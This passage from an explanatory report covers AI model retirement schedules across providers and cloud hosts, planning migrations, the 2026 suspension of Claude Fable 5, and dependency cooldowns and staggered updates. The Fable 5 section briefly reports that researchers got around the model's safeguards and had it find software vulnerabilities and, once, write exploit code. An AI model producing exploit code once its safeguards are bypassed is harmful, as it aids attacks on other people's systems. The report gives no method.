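| Azure Government | 14 October 2027 | None listed |

GitHub, an intermediary, set the first deadline. Its *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its coding assistant 25 days' notice, although OpenAI kept the model in its API for another seven months. The last deadline is in Microsoft's schedule for its US government cloud, as it stood in May 2026. There, Microsoft also suggested GPT-4.1 to customers leaving GPT-4o. OpenAI now recommends gpt-6-luna to users of either model, so customers who start on the same model may get different advice from different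 hosts.

Moving to Amazon Bedrock has sometimes given customers several more months with a Claude model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* gives end dates of 13 or 27 November 2026, depending on the region. AWS set an end date of 19 June 2026 for Claude 3.5 Haiku in three US regions, four months after Anthropic's own.

HKU SPACE's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle* describes a period of extended access for active users, which starts after a model has spent at least three months in "legacy" status and lasts at least another three. During this period, AWS may change the price, and customers shouldn't expect higher usage limits. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers customers to the model card, which can show the earliest date a model might be withdrawn.

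A host can also retire a model before its maker does. According to Private DevOps, Azure's retirement date for the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o was 1 October 2026, over three months before OpenAI's. Azure's date for gpt-5-2025-08-07 is apparently 5 February 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's shutdown. That date comes from an automated answer on Microsoft's support forum in March 2026, which took it from a customer's screenshot, so customers should check it in their own account before relying on it. They should also check whether the host will redirect requests after retirement, as Databricks sometimes does.

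OpenAI sometimes lets developers keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, which they have to arrange with its sales team. OpenAI doesn't promise to agree, so a company that can't finish migrating in time should ask as soon as the notice arrives.

A customer who keeps a copy of a model's weights and has computers that can run it faces no shutdown date. A hosting company could still stop offering the same model, although Microsoft listed no retirement date for gpt-oss-120b. A small downloaded model may not be good enough for an application's usual work, but it could keep essential tasks going while the customer moves to a better model.

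### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

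The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic responded that other models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. It complied with the order but argued that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a model. Most of what is public about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic, which said the order contained no details of the security concern.

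Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script got a normal answer just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order reached Anthropic. In the error message, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not available and advised him to use Opus 4.8. It didn't redirect his request, so an application without its own fallback would have stopped working.

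The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as "a fragile truce" between the company and the administration. Anthropic still had to restore access through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Using the same model through two hosts gave customers no protection, because the controls applied to the model itself.

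Using several models would have helped, since Anthropic's other models kept working. But moving work to the suggested replacement could have made it more concentrated. Suppose a company ran 30% of its work on Fable 5, 30% on Opus 4.8 and 10% on each of four other models, for an H of 0.22. If it had moved all its Fable work to Opus 4.8, 60% of its work would have depended on that model and H would have risen to 0.40. Dividing the Fable work equally among the five remaining models would have given an H of only about 0.23.

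Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few companies could have depended on it heavily. The next emergency withdrawal could involve a model that thousands of companies have used for a year. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model at short notice if it finds a security or compliance problem. A company therefore needs a fallback model it has already tested, preferably from another provider in case an order covers all of one provider's models.

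A suspended model may behave differently when it returns. Fable 5, for example, came back with a stricter safety classifier, so a company that had moved to another model would have had good reason to test Fable 5 again before moving back.

### Moving to a new model

Customers preparing for a withdrawal need to find every use of the old model. Anthropic's customers can download a record of their usage, broken down by model and API key. OpenAI's customers can have a program check each model's "shutdown_date" field every day, so they don't depend on someone reading an email. Emails can also contain mistakes. OpenAI's April 2026 notice included text-embedding-3-small, which it was not retiring.

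A company's own usage records won't show the models inside other companies' products. After the Fable 5 suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify direct and indirect uses, including those in coding tools and automated workflows. It also recommended that they record when access stopped and which model they used instead.

Automation services may give their own advice about replacements. Make's notice, *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, recommended Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to customers whose workflows used Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Anthropic now names Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 4.8 as the replacements for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

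A company can start with the provider's recommended replacement, but it should compare that model with at least one other. It should also check each model's earliest retirement date, which Anthropic publishes for its active models. If the company already uses the recommended model elsewhere, choosing a different one may keep its work more diverse, provided the two models don't make the same mistakes.

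OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost. Customers should do this while the old model is still available, and save its answers in case they need them after the shutdown.

The new model may also reject requests that the old one accepted. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onward return an error if an application changes the temperature setting, so an application that does this with Sonnet 4.5 could fail on every request after moving to Sonnet 5.5. A new model can also change the format of answers or the way it uses tools without causing an error, according to a summary of Microsoft's migration guide by baeke.info (2026).

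**Move the work in groups.** Tests can miss problems that appear only in real use, so the company should start with a small share of its live requests. Here is a possible schedule for Sonnet 4.5, with 61 days between the notice and the scheduled retirement:

| Date in 2026 | Day | What happens | Share of work on the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 0 | Notice arrives and the company starts its inventory | 0% |
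| 7 October | 7 | Side-by-side tests begin | 0% |
| 21 October | 21 | First group moves | 5% |
| 28 October | 28 | Second group moves | 25% |
| 4 November | 35 | Third group moves | 50% |
| 11 November | 42 | Last group moves | 100% |
| 30 November | 61 | Sonnet 4.5 is due to stop | 100% |

This leaves two weeks for testing and a week between groups. If the tests take longer, the company can use some of the 19 spare days at the end. The groups don't all have to move to the same model. One example in Microsoft's guide ends with the work deliberately split between deployments.

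**Finishing before the deadline leaves time to go back.** A company that finds a serious fault in the new model can return to Sonnet 4.5 only until 30 November. After that, it would have to move to another model. If the last group moves on 29 November, that group has one day to find a problem and return.

A week or two before the real date, a company can also rehearse the shutdown by blocking the old model's name in its own systems for an hour. Any application that fails was missing from the inventory, and the company can restore its access while someone fixes it. The rehearsal tests the emergency fallback too, which is much easier to repair while the old model is still running.

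## Allowing for what other customers do

A customer who delays installing a release usually relies on others to install it sooner and run into any faults. A delay that makes sense for each customer can therefore fail to protect them if they all choose it.

### When nobody goes first

Suppose a product runs on 100,000 machines, and a new release stops each machine two days after installation. The vendor needs one more day to withdraw the release.

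| How customers install the release | Fault appears | Release withdrawn | Machines that get the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at once, 95% after seven days | Day 2 | Day 3 | 5,000 |
| All at once | Day 2 | Day 3 | 100,000 |
| All after seven days | Day 9 | Day 10 | 100,000 |
| A tenth each day, from day 0 to day 9 | Day 2 | Day 3 | 30,000 |

When 5% of machines install the faulty release first, the other 95% never receive it. If those 5% wait too, every machine installs it on day 7 and stops on day 9. The delay then only postpones the failure by a week, and during that week the machines lack any security fixes in the release.

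In the last row, customers choose their delays at random. More machines get the fault than in the first row, but no customer has to volunteer to keep updating early.

The protection weakens as the early group shrinks, because a small group can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, an early group of 5,000 will almost certainly reveal it, but a group of 100 probably won't.

A customer with 50 machines in the early group has little reason to stay there. Waiting seven days would protect it, with almost no effect on how soon anyone finds a fault. Every other early customer can reason the same way.

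A vendor could offer a discount to customers who install immediately, or charge the others for the right to wait. Suppose one release in 100 has a fault like this, and each affected machine costs $100 to repair. Installing immediately then costs an average of $1 per machine per release, or $5,000 for the early group. The early group saves the owners of the other 95,000 machines an average of $95,000 per release. Vendor staging also avoids the problem, because the vendor decides which machines go first.

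### Default settings and warranty terms

Customers who never change their update settings all get the vendor's default. If every Falcon customer kept the default N-1 setting, only CrowdStrike and its early adopters would run the newest version. Everyone else would move to that version on the day it became N-1.

CrowdStrike offers early-adopter builds three to five days before they become the new N, and Mount Holyoke's Falcon guide suggests that a customer could try them on test machines. Mount Holyoke considers this testing less critical if most of the customer's machines are on N-1. That is reasonable advice for one college, but if most customers follow it, fewer will test each version before the rest depend on it.

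The guide also says that CrowdStrike recommends keeping sensors within N-2 for its breach warranty, which covers customers who suffer an attack despite using the product. The guide is a college's summary of a recommendation, so a company that wants to stay on an older or long-term version should check its own contract.

A limit of N-2 leaves customers only three versions to choose from, so H can't fall below 0.33. If 80% of machines stay on the default, N-1, and the rest split equally between N and N-2, H is 0.66.

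Official templates can also lead many customers to choose the same settings. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government security agency, publishes settings for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud services. ASD's *Device updates* sets the deferral for quality and feature updates to zero days. The stated reason is to avoid conflicts with other update policies. ASD uses a separate policy to speed up urgent security fixes.

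The two zeros have different effects. Organisations that follow the template still choose when to move to a new version of Windows, because another policy holds each machine on a named version. No similar policy delays the monthly quality updates, so these organisations are among the first to install them. A company that defers the same updates by ten days benefits from their experience.

### The European Union's rules on automatic updates

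In the Council of the EU's *Discussion Paper on automatic security updates in the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA)* (2023), Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Estonia, the Netherlands and Poland argued that products should install security updates automatically by default.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, largely follows this approach. Where automatic security updates are applicable, the manufacturer must turn them on by default. Users must have an easy way to turn them off and an option to postpone them temporarily. These requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and cover products on sale before then only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

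Many companies that use update groups may not be affected. The Act's introductory text excludes products for which users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates, including those intended for professional networks. It specifically mentions critical and industrial environments, where an automatic update could interrupt operations.

For consumer products, the default could put most customers on the same schedule. The Act requires installation within "an appropriate timeframe" but doesn't give a number of days, which may allow manufacturers to release an update in stages. If a manufacturer doesn't, a faulty security update could reach most of its home routers on the same night.

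Another rule requires manufacturers to provide security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible. Customers can then install the fixes promptly and delay the features, which reduces the security risk of staying on an older version.

### The dispute over new open-source packages

Programmers build much of their software from *packages*, pieces of ready-made code that other people publish. A program called a package manager downloads them from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. If an attacker takes over a publisher's account, the registry can deliver a malicious version to thousands of projects within minutes.

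In September 2025, an attacker tricked one npm publisher into revealing his login details and released malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, these packages had more than two billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours.

Two months later, William Woodruff published a blog post recommending that developers wait before installing new versions, a practice called a *dependency cooldown*. It works like a deferral for packages. Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). In eight of them, the attacker had less than a week before the attack was detected (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). Woodruff estimated that waiting a week or two would reduce exposure by 80 to 90%.

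Ten attacks are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, eight out of ten would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The data also include only attacks that people discovered and wrote about. They leave out attacks that nobody has noticed, which a one-week delay wouldn't stop.

GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in support of a three-day delay. This may be the survey in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, which covers the same number of incidents over the same years. That survey counts an attack as preventable if the registry removed the malicious version within seven days, so its total doesn't show how many attacks a three-day delay would have stopped. The incidents were also chosen because they were well known, and the survey isn't presented as a controlled study.

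Paterson (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait benefit from the suffering of those who don't. In his view, early installers become unpaid testers without agreeing to it. Some are just unlucky. Someone who installed the Python package litellm with a single command at the wrong moment in 2026 could have been hacked even if their project had a delay, because the command could run outside the project's settings.

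In carlana's thread about *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* on the discussion site Lobsters, Woodruff accepted that waiting is a form of free-riding. But he argued that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which have a financial incentive to find malicious packages quickly. He gave the recent attacks on LiteLLM and Trivy as examples. Both had victims, but companies that scan packages found the attacks without needing anyone to report harm.

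If Woodruff is right about detection, a delay can work even when every customer chooses it. Suppose all 100,000 machines in the earlier example wait seven days and a scanner finds malicious code on day 2. The registry can then remove the release before any machine installs it.

This reply is less convincing for ordinary mistakes. Scanners look for signs of malicious code, and a file like CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 would have shown few such signs. To find the fault, someone had to run the file on a machine with the right sensor version. With AI models, outside testers can try a new snapshot on its first day without relying on it for real work, which gives other customers some warning. But the testers are still likely to miss a fault that appears only with one company's documents.

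Attackers may also adapt by writing malicious code that stays inactive until the usual delay has passed, although a scanner could set its clock forward to try to trigger the code. A commenter in the Lobsters thread suggested that varied delays make an attacker's job harder. If every project waits seven days, the attacker knows when to expect installations to begin, but if the delays vary, the attacker has to investigate each target.

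Paterson would prefer an *upload queue*, in which the registry would hold each new version for a few days before releasing it to the public. During that time, scanners could examine it, volunteers could try it, and the registry could notify the package's other maintainers. A maintainer who hadn't planned a release would learn that someone had stolen a password. Debian, a free operating system, already makes new packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its "testing" edition.

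A queue would protect people who never change their settings, and Woodruff agreed that it would be a better technical solution. He expected it to be harder to introduce, because someone at the registry would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the wait. Paterson suggested that registries could charge companies for faster reviews and spend the money on security work.

However, a queue could make ordinary faults affect more people at once. When the wait ended, the new version would become available to everyone at the same moment, and only the volunteers would have run it. Another commenter in the thread proposed adding a random delay for each user, even if registries introduced queues. Scanners would then examine the package during the queue, and it would roll out gradually afterwards.

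### What package tools have adopted

Support for delays spread quickly. The JavaScript package managers pnpm, Yarn, Bun and npm all added it between September 2025 and February 2026. Python's pip and uv now support delays of a set length, and Bundler for Ruby has done so since June 2026. In August 2026, Go and Composer still had only proposals for supporting delays.

More recently, some tools have turned delays on by default:

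| Tool | What waits | Default delay |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code, a code editor | Automatic updates to extensions | 2 hours |
| pnpm 11 | Newly published packages | 1 day |
| Dependabot | Proposals for routine updates | 3 days |
| Renovate, with its "best practices" settings | Proposals for npm updates | 3 days |
| Snyk | Proposals for automatic upgrades | 21 days, which users can't change |

Kochan announced the one-day delay in *pnpm 11.0*, and Nesbitt describes the VS Code, Renovate and Snyk settings. In July 2026, GitHub introduced a three-day default delay for Dependabot, its program for proposing package updates to developers (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

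These different defaults spread out installation dates somewhat, though nobody planned it. GitHub chose three days partly to match other tools, which is convenient for developers but puts more of them on the same delay.

Before the default changed, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined how developers chose a delay. They studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, only 135 (9%) had ever set a delay, and none of those had removed it completely.

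Security was a reason in 83 of the 92 cases where the developers' motives were clear. In 43 cases, they were responding to a warning from a program that checks code and settings for security problems. One such program, zizmor, warns about any delay shorter than seven days. This may help explain why so many developers chose seven days, though Woodruff's post had also recommended seven days.

A project can use several package systems and set a different delay for each. Tanaka and colleagues found 244 cases with a general delay, and 64.3% of them used exactly seven days. The chance that two random cases had the same delay was therefore at least 0.643², or 0.41, and at most 0.54, if all the other cases had shared a single delay.

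Of the 2,550 combinations of project and package system, about 90% had no delay. If these projects kept GitHub's new default, they all moved from zero days to three. The chance that two random combinations have the same delay would be about 0.82 both before and after the change. The default gives scanners more time, but it does little to spread projects over different dates.

Actual installation dates vary more than these settings do. Projects check for updates on different schedules, and developers often take time to accept Dependabot's proposals. The projects in the study were also among the most popular on GitHub, so smaller ones may behave differently.

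A default delay can also miss some updates. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, so a faulty security fix can reach every project without the three-day wait. For the automated tasks that run on GitHub, Dependabot measures a version's age from the date of its code, not the date of its release. Nesbitt points out that code written 100 days ago but released yesterday would pass a seven-day delay. VS Code doesn't delay extensions published by Microsoft, GitHub or OpenAI, or anything a user installs by hand.

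A company that chooses its own delay should check its tools' default settings and how much use a release will have had by the time the delay ends. It can avoid the most common date by waiting five or nine days instead of seven, if its security needs allow. It can also have a small group of its own update early and report faults to the vendor, which helps other customers.

### How AI customers are spread across model versions

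Customers who pin an older AI snapshot also depend on other people to try the new one, as ChatGPT users did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The protection for customers as a group depends partly on how many use each snapshot, and retiring old snapshots can quickly move customers back onto the same one.

To calculate H for one provider's customers, an analyst needs the share of work that goes to each snapshot. Market shares by company aren't enough. Suppose four AI companies have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market. The chance that two random requests go to the same company is:

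*0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30*

If each company's customers all use a single snapshot, the chance that two requests reach the same snapshot is also 0.30. If each company's customers are spread equally over four, the chance falls to 0.075. Market shares are the same in both cases, but H among each company's own customers is 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

Usage figures from a service that resells many companies' models would be more detailed, but they would cover only that service's customers, who may switch models more readily than a bank that buys directly from one provider. The result also depends on whether the service counts requests, words or money. If it groups several dated snapshots under one name, H will come out too high. Figures from a provider's investors need particular care, because the investors benefit when that provider appears popular.

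Company market shares and one reseller's traffic are therefore not a sound basis for estimating H for AI customers. Providers are much better placed to calculate it, since they process the requests and bill for them by model. Even one figure would help. If a provider disclosed that 60% of its requests went to one snapshot, H would be between 0.36 and 0.52, however the other 40% were divided.
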